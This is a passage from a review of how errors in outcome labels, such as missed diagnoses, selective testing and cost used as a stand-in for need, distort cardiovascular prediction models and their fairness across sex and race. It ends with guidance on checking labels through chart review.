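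White patients received troponin tests more often than Black patients before matching, but less often afterwards. Among matched patients in Boston, doctors ordered the test for 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients, and the difference in Michigan was almost the same. For BNP, the difference between Black and White patients was not consistent across the two hospitals. If the matched patients were at equal risk, a label that treated a missing troponin result as "no heart attack" would miss a larger share of White patients' heart attacks. But the matching did not include medical history, and Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues could not tell whether doctors were testing one group too little or the other too much.

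### Groups that a model can identify from images

The simulation results depended heavily on whether the model had information about which group a patient belonged to. Medical images can contain this information even when group is not entered as an input. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) tested how its presence in images affects the damage from label errors in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, and Jones and Glocker (2025) summarise the results in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*.

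An example shows what they expected to find. Suppose that half the patients are women, a quarter of women's "yes" labels are wrongly changed to "no", and the model reports disease when its estimate is above 50%. If the images reveal sex, the model learns to estimate women's risk at 75% of its true value and men's risk correctly. It then reports disease only when a woman's true risk is above 67%, compared with 50% for a man. If the images contain no information about sex, the model learns to estimate everyone's risk at 87.5% of its true value. The threshold is then a true risk of 57% for both sexes, so the errors affect women less but also affect men.

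Jones and colleagues used five datasets of skin photographs, retina photographs and chest X-rays, and divided patients by sex, age, race or skin tone, which gave 11 comparisons. They first trained models to identify each patient's group. The models identified sex poorly from retina photographs (AUROC 0.64) and well from chest X-rays (about 0.98). They then changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative, trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels.

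Where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell more in the affected group the easier that group was to identify, but mostly did not fall in the other group. In one chest X-ray dataset, however, altering women's labels also made the model less accurate for men. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model learned separate rules for the two sexes and so had fewer examples for learning the men's rule.

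However, the comparisons differed in how many labels the researchers altered. All six comparisons above 0.9 came from two chest X-ray datasets in which most of the images showed disease. Judging by the published disease rates, altering a quarter of the positive labels made 16% to 24% of the affected group's labels wrong in the X-ray datasets, but only 3% to 8% in the skin and retina datasets. Even if a skin or retina model had reproduced every error, it would have lost only 3 to 8 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the apparent effect of identifiable groups could therefore come from the higher share of wrong labels in the X-ray datasets.

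Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided much of this problem by using a single task, sorting mammograms into denser and less dense breast tissue. Density is not a disease, but the effect of the errors should be similar. Within one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories from "dense" to "not dense". Some groups were made up of images from one manufacturer's scanners, and a model could identify these groups perfectly. Another group was a random third of the images, which a model could identify no better than by chance.

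The researchers chose each model's threshold using a validation set, a separate batch of images, so that the model flagged 10% of the images labelled "not dense". They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training data. The table gives the share of dense images that the models found in the group with altered labels.

| Group with altered labels | Share of all images | No altered labels | Altered training labels, correct validation labels | Altered training and validation labels |
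|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 92% | 91% | 83% |
| Fujifilm scanners | 3% | 92% | 75% | 73% |
| GE scanners | 8% | 91% | 78% | 73% |
| Hologic scanners | 89% | 92% | 90% | 52% |

With correct validation labels, the errors did serious damage only in the small groups that the model could identify. Altering the Fujifilm labels barely changed the results for the other two manufacturers. These results support Jones and colleagues' explanation, although the random group was also much larger than the Fujifilm and GE groups. The Hologic group was just as easy to identify, but it made up most of the validation set, so the threshold adjusted to its lower scores.

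With altered validation labels, this adjustment moved the threshold in the wrong direction. After the change to the Hologic labels, about 19% of the validation images labelled "not dense" were actually dense, judging by the published counts. If the model can flag only 10% of the images labelled "not dense", it can flag at most about half of the dense ones among them. The threshold therefore rose until the model missed nearly half of all dense images from Hologic scanners. A hospital could make the same mistake if it set the threshold for a heart attack model using labels that missed many heart attacks, even if the model ranked patients well.

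### Equal error rates in groups of different sizes

Label errors can harm groups unequally even when they are equally common in each group. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, flipped labels at random in both directions across whole datasets and measured calibration in the largest and smallest groups. The data covered topics such as income, employment, credit and online comments, and none were clinical.

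Calibration error changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group in every dataset, and changing 5% of the training labels could make a significant difference in that group. A further experiment used small photographs, with a minority group that made up 30% of the data, and training methods designed to tolerate label errors. Calibration stayed stable in the majority group while fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but it worsened in the minority group even at low error rates. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a large group still has enough correctly labelled examples for the model to learn from, while a small group may not. The same could easily happen in clinical data. Only 69 of the 1,821 patients in the heart failure study by Sumsion and colleagues were Black, so a 5% error rate would leave about 65 with correct labels.

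Percentage changes may exaggerate the contrast. If one group's calibration error rises from 1 to 2 percentage points, that is a 100% increase, while a rise from 4 to 5 points in another group is only a 25% increase. Adebayo and colleagues also changed test labels without changing the model, and again found larger percentage changes in the smallest group. In the income data, changing 10% of the test labels altered the measured calibration error by at least 20%. These label errors distorted the fairness check but did not change the model's predictions for anyone.

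### Invented errors and assumed truth

The experiments on images agree with those of Ceccon and colleagues, who also found that errors in women's chest X-ray labels mainly harmed women. Label errors mostly harm the group with the wrong labels if the model can identify that group. Otherwise, the harm spreads across all groups and may be too small to detect if few labels are wrong.

It is less clear how much damage real errors would do. The image researchers picked patients at random, within a group or within one density category, and changed their labels. The model could still learn from the many similar patients whose labels stayed correct. If doctors miss nearly every heart attack in women without chest pain, few correctly labelled examples of those heart attacks remain, so real errors could do more damage than random ones. Adebayo and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that real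 errors may disrupt training less than artificial ones. Chang and Wiens made part of their work more realistic by predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from real intensive care records and simulating only doctors' decisions about whom to test.

The labels treated as correct may also be wrong. Jones and colleagues warn that some of their datasets may already have had missed diagnoses, though they expect these to have a smaller effect than the errors they added. Because they also used the original labels to test the models, missed diagnoses in those labels could make the experiment underestimate the harm. Stanley and colleagues also had to assume that the density labels were accurate.

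Entirely simulated data avoid this problem, but methods that work on them can depend on knowledge that nobody has about real patients. The auditing tool in *KAISEN* correctly classified the cause of the gap in all 144 simulated cases where its assumptions held. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of inputs that reveal a patient's group, it correctly classified none of the 48 gaps caused by the model and gave no warning that it had failed.

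All these experiments also measure only how label errors affect the model's predictions. They cannot show how often heart disease labels have errors that differ between patient groups, or whether the resulting predictions would change anyone's treatment.

### When unequal errors lead to unequal performance

Unequal label noise does not always produce unequal performance. When the errors are missed cases, a gap arises only if the model learns from them in a way that affects one group more. This can happen when the model's inputs include or reveal a patient's group, or when the errors are concentrated among patients with symptoms or risk levels more common in one group. The gap is larger when more cases are missed, and a small group is more vulnerable because it has fewer correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

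The choice of performance measure also affects whether a gap appears. If sicker patients are at least as likely as healthier ones to have their disease recorded, a model can rank patients correctly within each group even when its predicted risks and the comparisons between groups are wrong.

Label errors can make a model worse without creating a gap between groups. In the mammography experiment with a random group, altering training and validation labels reduced the share of dense images that the model found from about 91% to 83%. The share fell by almost the same amount in the two random groups whose labels were all correct, so comparing the three groups would not have revealed the decline.

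## Models trained on different labels for the same health problem

Researchers can also study label errors by defining the same disease in two ways and training or testing a model on each version, with the same patients and inputs. The labels then contain errors that arise in ordinary care instead of errors added by researchers. However, researchers usually cannot tell which version is closer to true disease status.

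### Diagnosis codes and prescriptions

In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, van Os, Kanning and colleagues (2022) compared labels for a first heart attack, stroke or TIA in the records of Dutch general practices. They followed 89,491 people aged 40 to 65 for a median of eight years and predicted each person's risk from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Under their broad definition, a patient had an event if the GP entered a diagnosis code or started the patient on an anti-clotting drug such as clopidogrel or aspirin. Under the narrow definition, only a diagnosis code counted. The researchers trained a model on each definition and tested both models on the broad one, using patients left out of training.

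The two models ranked patients equally well, with a concordance index (the equivalent of AUROC for outcomes followed over time) of 0.67. But the model trained on diagnosis codes greatly underestimated risk. The event rate under the broad definition was about 2.3 times what this model predicted, so a patient with a 10% risk would get an estimate of just over 4%. The label error equation predicts this pattern when a label misses a similar share of cases at every level of risk.

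The label mattered more than the other choices van Os and colleagues tested. Dropping every patient with a missing measurement made the predictions about 1.7 times too high, and collecting baseline measurements over a longer period made no relevant difference.

The exact size of the label's effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports event rates of 3.4% under the narrow definition and 7.5% under the broad one. Its case counts (4,505 and 6,736) match the broad rate but imply a narrow rate of 5.0%. If the counts are right, the estimates should have been too low by a factor of about 1.5.

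The narrow definition may also have been closer to the truth. By subtraction, about 2,070 of the 6,736 events under the broad definition were identified only by an aspirin prescription. In the early years of the study, Dutch GPs also prescribed aspirin as a painkiller and to people who had never had a heart attack or stroke. If none of these patients had an event, the broad label overstated the number of events by more than 40%, and the model trained on diagnosis codes was nearly right. Van Os and colleagues had no reference standard to check which definition was more accurate. They also did not report results by sex. Because sex was an input, their models could have learned any difference between women and men in how often GPs recorded a diagnosis or prescribed aspirin.

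### Blank fields in heart scan reports

Changing only the test labels can alter a model's apparent accuracy. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a public model that uses an ECG to estimate whether a patient has a valve problem or another structural heart fault. They took their labels from the echocardiogram reports of 45,878 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset. These reports have a separate field for each problem, and doctors often leave fields blank. The researchers first treated a blank as "no disease", as the model's developers had, and then repeated the test using only reports in which the doctor had filled in the field.

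For a leaking aortic valve, the model's AUROC was 0.730 with blanks counted as "no" and 0.634 with blanks left out. For fluid around the heart, the figures were 0.765 and 0.680. The model and its predictions were identical in both tests. Otabor and colleagues explain that counting blanks as "no" makes the model look better than it is, because patients with a blank field tend to have low scores. Leaving them out makes it look worse than it is, because doctors tend to fill in the field when they already suspect a problem, and it is hard to tell which of those patients have one. The true AUROC probably lies between the two figures.

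The developers had checked the rule about blanks at their own hospitals, where doctors reviewed 50 cases for each label and found at most one error. But doctors there almost always completed these fields, so the rule can be accurate at those hospitals and still be unreliable at others.

A rule can miss many cases even when few of its "no" labels are wrong, as with narrowing of the aortic valve. Doctors in Boston had graded its severity in only 11.5% of reports, but most reports contained measurements of blood flow through the valve. Otabor and colleagues used these measurements to find that 278 of the 40,606 patients whom the rule would have labelled "no" had the disease. The rule would have been wrong for only 0.7% of these patients, but would have missed roughly one in eight of the approximately 2,300 cases in the whole dataset.

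Otabor and colleagues found no large differences between women and men, or between ethnic groups, on a combined label for any structural problem. They did not report how the change in the rule about blanks affected each group. They also mention TARGET-AI, which used the same Boston data and took its labels from the text of discharge summaries. The two studies evaluated different systems, so a difference in their results could not be attributed to the labels.

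To test Chen and colleagues' example directly, researchers would train one model on labels from phrases in notes and another on labels from codes. They would then evaluate both models, separately for women and men, against a diagnosis that depended on neither source. The heart failure study by Sumsion and colleagues compared notes and codes as inputs to a classifier, not as sources of labels.

### Models trained only on patients who had a test

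Some developers leave untested patients out of the training data rather than guess their outcomes. The model then learns from selective labels, which exist only for patients whom clinicians chose to test. The other common choice is to label untested patients "no", and Chang and colleagues' theorems about undertesting concern that choice.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied what happens when such a model is used on untested patients. Their outcome was acute coronary syndrome, which doctors confirm by catheterization, threading a tube into the coronary arteries to look for blockages. The data came from a Boston emergency department, where 2,437 visits were followed by catheterization within ten days and 65,854 others by neither catheterization nor a stress test.

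The researchers started with three ECG models that other groups had trained on large collections of recordings, then trained them further on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The models did well among catheterized patients, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no such label, so the researchers checked whether the scores predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance. All three models also tended to give lower scores to untested patients who died within 30 days than to those who survived.

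To find out whether the choice of label was responsible, Schubert and colleagues trained further models on 14,367 ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had catheterization. They used the same training procedure and changed only the diagnosis that counted as "yes". The options were:

- a heart attack with a blocked artery, meaning that little or no blood was getting past the blockage
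- a heart attack with ST elevation on the ECG
- a heart attack without ST elevation
- unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but troponin does not show any death of heart muscle
- any acute coronary syndrome, which combined unstable angina and the heart attacks with and without ST elevation

They then applied each model to the Boston patients. The table gives each model's AUROC for its own label in Chongqing, for a stent or bypass among catheterized patients in Boston, and for later cardiac events among untested patients in Boston.

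| Training label | Own label, Chongqing | Stent or bypass, catheterized | Later events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with ST elevation | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without ST elevation | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.517 |

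A developer who evaluated these models only on catheterized patients would have chosen the one for any acute coronary syndrome, which had the highest AUROC in that group. Among untested patients, that model barely predicted later events, while the blocked-artery model predicted them fairly well.

The unstable angina model ranked untested patients backwards. Within 30 days, 34.3% of patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. A hospital that used the model to choose which patients to call back for tests would have chosen the lower-risk group. For the blocked-artery model, the event rate rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth to 30.5% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome combined both patterns, with events common at both low and high scores.

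### How selective labels reverse a prediction

Schubert and colleagues propose an explanation based on why doctors order tests. An alarming ECG may be reason enough for catheterization. When the ECG looks normal, doctors order the procedure only if something else worries them, such as typical chest pain. Patients tested despite a normal ECG are therefore an unusual group, and many have disease that the ECG does not show. A model that receives only the ECG can learn that a normal one is a sign of disease.

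An invented example shows how the reversal arises. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 patients have unstable angina, so the ECG does not help predict it. The ECG does help predict blocked-artery heart attacks, which 20 patients in the normal group and 200 in the abnormal group have had. Nobody has both conditions. Doctors recognise unstable angina mainly from symptoms and test 80% of patients who have it. Among all other patients, they test 5% of those with a normal ECG and 50% of those with an abnormal one.

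| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 125 | 530 |
| Unstable angina, among tested | 80 (64%) | 80 (15%) |
| Blocked-artery heart attack, among tested | 1 (1%) | 100 (19%) |
| Either condition, among tested | 81 (65%) | 180 (34%) |
| Patients not tested | 875 | 470 |
| Either condition, among untested | 39 (4%) | 120 (26%) |

A model trained on the tested patients to predict either condition estimates a risk of 65% for a normal ECG and 34% for an abnormal one. Both figures are correct for tested patients. But among untested patients, those with an abnormal ECG are about six times as likely to be ill as those with a normal one, and the model ranks them lower. A model trained to predict only blocked-artery heart attacks estimates 1% for a normal ECG and 19% for an abnormal one. These figures understate the risk of having either condition, but they rank the untested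 patients correctly.

The mathematics follows from Bayes' rule. For patients with the same ECG, let a be the chance that doctors test someone with unstable angina, and b the chance that they test someone without it. Then:

odds of unstable angina among tested patients = original odds × a / b

odds of unstable angina among untested patients = original odds × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

In the example, every patient's original odds of unstable angina are 1 to 9. Among tested patients, the odds are 16 times as high for those with a normal ECG (0.80 / 0.05), but only 1.6 times as high for those with an abnormal one (0.80 / 0.50). The ranking for the combined label reverses when the resulting difference in unstable angina is larger than the opposite difference in heart attacks. In the example, unstable angina is 49 percentage points more common in tested patients with a normal ECG than in those with an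 abnormal one, while heart attacks are only 18 points less common.

Schubert and colleagues also simulated this process. They calculated the exact risks among tested patients, so any failure came from the labels, not from poor training. When 70% of cases were invisible to the model and testing was random, the scores ranked untested patients better than chance. As doctors relied more on information the model lacked, the AUROC fell, reaching 0.38 when they relied on it fully. With this kind of testing, the ranking reversed once invisible cases made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. In the Chongqing training data, unstable angina accounted for 70% of acute coronary syndromes.

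A standard statistical correction gives more weight to the tested patients who most resemble untested ones. When the researchers judged resemblance by the model's input alone, the correction did not help, and the AUROC stayed at 0.378. When they also used the clinical sign that had prompted doctors to test, the AUROC rose to 0.638. Training only on the cases detectable from the model's input also gave an AUROC of 0.638. In a real hospital, the first solution requires a record of the sign that prompted each test, and the second requires labels that separate the subtypes of the disease.

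### Other explanations for the reversal

The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, but not that it did so in Boston. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that later cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. Many people with a missed acute coronary syndrome have no event within 30 days, and others have events for different reasons.

The same reversal could occur because doctors sometimes decide against catheterization when a patient is too frail or too ill from another condition. Such patients may have very abnormal ECGs and a high risk of death without any missed blockage. The untested group clearly included some very sick people, since deaths within 30 days followed 4.6% of untested visits, compared with 5.4% of visits with catheterization. The dataset excludes patients with certain existing conditions, which should reduce this problem but may not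 remove it.

The result for unstable angina has another possible cause. In the Chongqing training data, the numbers of patients with unstable angina and with the two kinds of heart attack add up exactly to the total for acute coronary syndrome. Every heart attack therefore counted as a "no" in training the unstable angina model, which would have taught it to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack. Among catheterized patients in Boston, the model also tended to give lower scores to those who later had cardiac events than to those who did not (AUROC 0.402), so the reversal did not depend entirely on moving from tested to untested patients. The three models trained in Boston do not have this labeling problem, because their label was treatment with a stent or bypass.

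Heart attacks without ST elevation fit the theory less well. When describing their methods, Schubert and colleagues grouped them with unstable angina as conditions that an ECG may not show, but the model trained on them remained useful among untested patients. It also predicted its own label better than the unstable angina model predicted its own (0.737 against 0.618), so these heart attacks may leave more signs on an ECG than the researchers expected.

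Schubert and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, but their theory suggests how women could be worse off. In the Edinburgh study by Shah and colleagues, women with acute coronary syndrome were less likely than men to have ST elevation. If a larger share of women's disease does not show on the ECG, a label that combines all forms of the disease would be more misleading for women, even if catheterization correctly identified every tested woman's disease.

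### Medical costs as a label for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and his colleagues had already studied a badly chosen label in a tool that was in use, a programme that used predicted medical costs to decide which patients needed extra help. The label was a problem because care cost less for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, describe the result as an underestimate of disease in poor patients that shifted help to healthier people, but the 2019 study was about race.

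Suppose a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill, but the Black patient has more trouble getting appointments, so their care will cost $8,000 next year, compared with $10,000 for the White patient. A programme that enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 will take only the White patient. If costs rise in proportion to illness, a Black patient has to be 25% sicker than a White patient to qualify. The developer would not see this problem in its own tests, because both cost predictions are correct.

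Unlike a missed diagnosis, the cost label contains no factual error, because the hospital did spend less on the Black patient. Cost would be the right label for an insurer that only wanted to predict its spending. The error arises when somebody uses predicted spending as a measure of illness.

A developer could predict the number of chronic diseases a patient has instead of cost, which is closer to what the programme is meant to address. But that number usually comes from diagnosis codes, and patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. Changing the label would remove the error caused by cheaper treatment of diagnosed patients, but not the error caused by missed diagnoses.

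Some labels also depend on formulas that contain assumptions about race. Zhao and colleagues give the example of kidney function, which laboratories estimate from a blood test. In Britain, the calculation used to adjust for ethnicity, and critics have questioned this because the adjustment can affect whether Black patients qualify for specialist care or a transplant. If a developer defines kidney disease by a cutoff on this estimate, changing the formula will change some patients' labels even though their kidneys have not changed.

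### A score for atrial fibrillation

Label errors are harder to trace in established risk scores because the people who test a score seldom have better labels than the people who built it. CHARGE-AF, for example, estimates a person's five-year risk of developing atrial fibrillation, and doctors can use it to choose whom to screen. The score counts being White as a risk factor.

*Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models* (Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues, 2022) tested CHARGE-AF in three datasets, the largest of which covered 4.75 million American patients. A predicted risk of 5% or more counted as high. Among people aged 75 to 84 in the largest dataset, the share of future cases that the score flagged as high risk was 17 percentage points lower in Black patients than in White patients. Among those aged 65 to 74, it was 31 points lower in women than in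 men. The score does not include sex, but it includes height and weight, which differ between the sexes.

An accurate score could also produce these gaps. If women really have a lower risk, an accurate score will put fewer of them above 5%, so it will miss more of the women who later develop the condition but raise fewer false alarms. Specificity in the same age groups was 33 points higher in women than in men and 23 points higher in Black patients than in White patients.

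The race term is the part of the score most likely to reflect a label error. The monitoring studies suggest that atrial fibrillation is less common in Black Americans, but also that doctors may miss more of their cases. If Black patients' cases were missing from the data used to build the score, the race term would combine a real difference in how common the condition is with a difference in how often it is diagnosed. A clinic that used the score to select people for screening would then screen too few Black patients and leave more of their cases unrecorded.

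Kartoun and colleagues could not separate these two parts because they tested the score against recorded diagnoses. Their rule for identifying atrial fibrillation had a PPV of 92% in earlier checks. That figure pools all patients and does not count missed cases, so the rule could have missed many more cases in one group than in another.

### PREVENT and QRISK

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations estimate the risk of a heart attack, stroke or heart failure over 10 or 30 years in people aged 30 to 79. According to *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease* (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023), the developers built and tested the equations on 46 datasets, some from research cohorts and others from health records, with 6.6 million people in total. They also considered atrial fibrillation and disease of the leg arteries as outcomes,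 but were concerned that neither kind of data identified these conditions consistently.

Researchers who test PREVENT identify events in very different ways. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* uses MESA, whose staff try to telephone participants or their families every year. If someone reports a possible heart attack or stroke, staff request the medical records, and experts decide whether the event meets fixed criteria. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, a study of American veterans with and without rheumatoid arthritis, uses hospital codes. It counts heart failure only when that was the main diagnosis, to keep the positive predictive value (PPV) high. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease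 Risk Equations*, tested the equations on fatal events.

The choice of label affects how accurate PREVENT appears. If a strict rule missed many heart failure cases, perfectly calibrated equations would seem to predict too many. These studies also cover different populations, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of the labels.

PREVENT has separate equations for women and men, and AJMC (2026) reports that it ranked patients about equally well in both sexes in a study of health records. The equations leave out race because the developers reasoned that it stands in for unequal living conditions and that including it could suggest a biological difference. An optional version adds a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Khan and colleagues report good calibration among Black adults, with a slope of 1.11, where 1 is ideal. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* also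 reports good calibration across racial and ethnic groups in a later test of more than 361,000 patients.

Other tests found larger differences. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups, mean calibration, for which 1 is again ideal, was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients. The equations were therefore wrong in opposite directions for the two groups, although they ranked patients about equally well within each. Among Asian patients, mean calibration ranged from 1.04 in those of Southeast Asian origin to 1.39 in Korean patients. One reason may be that the development data included relatively few Asian patients. They made up 3% of those data, while Asian people made up 6% of the American population, according to *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*.

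The largest gap was in young adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) followed 161,202 members of a Californian health system who were in their thirties. For Black participants, the equations predicted only 0.54 times as many events as were recorded, compared with 0.96 to 1.07 times for the other groups. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to the equations did not improve the predictions.

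Gauen and colleagues identified events from diagnosis codes, so label errors could have affected these ratios. Black participants had 203 recorded events, a rate of 1.4%, while the equations predicted about 0.76%. Missed cases cannot explain this gap, because counting them would widen it. For false positives alone to explain it, about 93 of the 203 events would have to be false, with almost no false events in the other groups. The Norwegian chart review found far fewer errors than that in codes for heart attacks and heart failure, though its patients were older and from a different country.

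Errors in the data used to build PREVENT probably do not explain the gap either. Because the equations do not include race, missed events in Black patients would have made the estimates too low for similar patients of every race. A gap this large more likely means that young Black adults in this health system were at higher risk than others with the same measurements.

Miscalibration can also have causes unrelated to labels. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* reports that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol. If one group receives fewer statins than another, its risk could appear underestimated even if every event were labeled correctly. In the study that AJMC describes, filling in missing measurements with typical values for the patient's race and sex left the ranking of patients by risk intact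 but made PREVENT underestimate risk by more.

Zhao and colleagues write that older tools based on the American Framingham study were unevenly calibrated among White, South Asian and Black people in Britain. Later versions of the British QRISK equations included ethnicity, which PREVENT omits, as well as deprivation, and their developers checked calibration in separate groups. These predictors allow the equations to reflect real differences in risk that PREVENT cannot take into account, but also any differences in diagnosis that the outcome labels contain.

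The source of the labels therefore matters especially for a model that includes ethnicity, sex or age. English GP records omitted about 30% of heart attacks with good supporting evidence in people aged 80 or over, so a model trained on them alone could predict a 14% risk for an 80-year-old whose true risk was 20%. Adding hospital records would recover most of these cases, but not heart attacks that neither doctors nor patients had recognised.

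### Whether label errors explain known gaps between groups

Most evaluations that find unequal performance do not test whether label errors caused it. Mihan and colleagues describe a study of 109,490 outpatients in Tennessee in which models predicted cardiovascular disease within ten years. The models detected a smaller share of women's cases than of men's. Neither removing sex and race from the inputs nor balancing the number of patients from each group significantly reduced the bias. Balancing the proportion of cases narrowed the gap between women and men but not between racial groups, and made the models less accurate.

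Label errors could help explain why these remedies failed. The outcomes came from health records, and if doctors had missed a larger share of disease in women than in men, balancing the training data would not have added the missing diagnoses. But the remedies would also have failed if the inputs were less informative about women's risk. Every version of the model used the same labels, so comparing the versions cannot separate these explanations.

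A study of stroke suggests that gaps in model performance between groups can have causes other than unequal recording. According to Mihan and colleagues, it combined four American research cohorts, including MESA, with a total of 62,482 adults. One machine learning model had a concordance index of 0.70 in Black women and 0.75 in White women, and 0.66 in Black men and 0.69 in White men. Cohorts that contact participants regularly should miss fewer strokes than routine records do, so unequal recording is less likely to explain the gap. A cohort can still miss a stroke that no doctor diagnosed.

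Researchers could test for label errors more directly in a cohort that has both expert-reviewed events and ordinary diagnosis codes for the same people. They would train one model on each set of labels, test both against the reviewed events, and compare the results by sex and ethnic group. If the gap between groups was smaller for the model trained on reviewed events, errors in the codes would account for the difference between the two models.

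## How developers can check a label

Most developers can check a label against their own hospital's records, though few have a cohort in which experts have reviewed every event. Testing the model on more patients from the same source can't replace this check because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, the test labels can contain the same systematic errors.

### Comparing the label with what the model should predict

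*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure developed through work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. The developer first states the ideal target, the quantity that would best inform the decision the model supports. The developer then identifies the actual target, the variable the model predicts. People who use a model often don't know its actual target. In one example, a manager describes a model as a "risk engine", and the person checking it has to read the vendor's promotional material to learn that it predicts next year's medical costs.

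Their list of common mismatches includes models that predict the onset of diseases such as heart failure. The ideal target is the start of the disease, but the actual target is a bill with a diagnosis code. They rate the risk of bias as high because whether a patient receives the code depends partly on the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to choose which patients to send for an echocardiogram. The ideal target is whether a patient has heart failure now, diagnosed or not. The label is whether the patient's record contains two heart failure codes within a year. The developer lists the ways this label could miss more disease in one group than another, and the evidence that could reveal each one.

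| Where a case is lost | Why the loss could differ between groups | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient does not seek care | Cost, distance, milder or less familiar symptoms | Screening a random sample |
| Clinicians do not test | Symptoms that suggest another illness | Testing rates at equal risk |
| The doctor or coder leaves out the diagnosis | Insurance, type of ward, other illnesses | Chart review |
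| The rule requires two codes | Fewer visits per year | Chart review of patients with one code |
| Another hospital treated the patient | Frequent moves or changes of insurer | Linked records |

Obermeyer and colleagues check a label by comparing the ideal target, the outcome the model is meant to predict, between patient groups at each model score. They had no direct measure of health needs for the cost model, so they used several approximations. Black patients had more flare-ups of chronic disease in the following year than White patients with the same score. Blood pressure, cholesterol and other test results mostly showed the same pattern.

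The decision also determines which errors matter most. In emergency triage, a needless early assessment does little harm, but a missed critical illness can be fatal, so the developer should give the most weight to sensitivity. When Obermeyer and colleagues studied triage at one medical centre, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss. The researchers translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the records, and found that the existing triage score caught more of these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

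### Designing a chart review

Chart review can measure label errors that arise after a doctor has investigated the patient, but it can't detect disease that nobody looked for. Many reviews measure only some of these errors because they cover only patients who have the label. *Assessing Phenotype Definitions for Algorithmic Fairness* (Sun, Bhave and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 33 studies that checked heart attack definitions. All 33 reported positive predictive value, but only 11 reported sensitivity and five reported specificity.

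To compare groups, a developer needs charts from labelled and unlabelled patients in each group. A single random sample will contain too few patients from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of labelled patients, a random sample of 1,000 labelled patients will include about 50 from that group, and a PPV near 80% estimated from those 50 will have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

Developers should draw the unlabelled charts from everyone without the label. In *Development and validation of a heart failure with preserved ejection fraction cohort*, reviewers read the charts of 100 patients an algorithm had identified as having a common form of heart failure, and of 100 patients without a heart failure code. Everyone in the comparison group had had an echocardiogram, so the review could not find missed cases among patients who had never had one.

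Reviewers should not know a patient's label or model score, because either could influence how they judge an ambiguous chart. *From patient care to research*, a study of Canadian general practices, ran its labelling algorithms only after the reviewers had finished, so the reviewers could not see the labels. If the chart displays billing codes, the developer has to hide those too.

Reviewers also need fixed criteria and practice in applying them. *Developing EMR-based algorithms to Identify hospital adverse events*, a plan for a review of 10,000 charts, describes one way to prepare. Two clinical experts test a written manual on 50 charts and revise it. The reviewers then practise on 25 charts, discuss their disagreements, and read another 25 independently. If their agreement is too low, they receive more training and try again with 25 new charts.

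The plan measures agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each find the disease in 10% of charts and agree on 90% of all charts. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.44, below the plan's minimum of 0.60. If each had found the disease in half the charts, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Developers should therefore report both raw agreement and kappa for each group. If reviewers disagreed more often about women's charts than men's, the reference standard would be less reliable for women.

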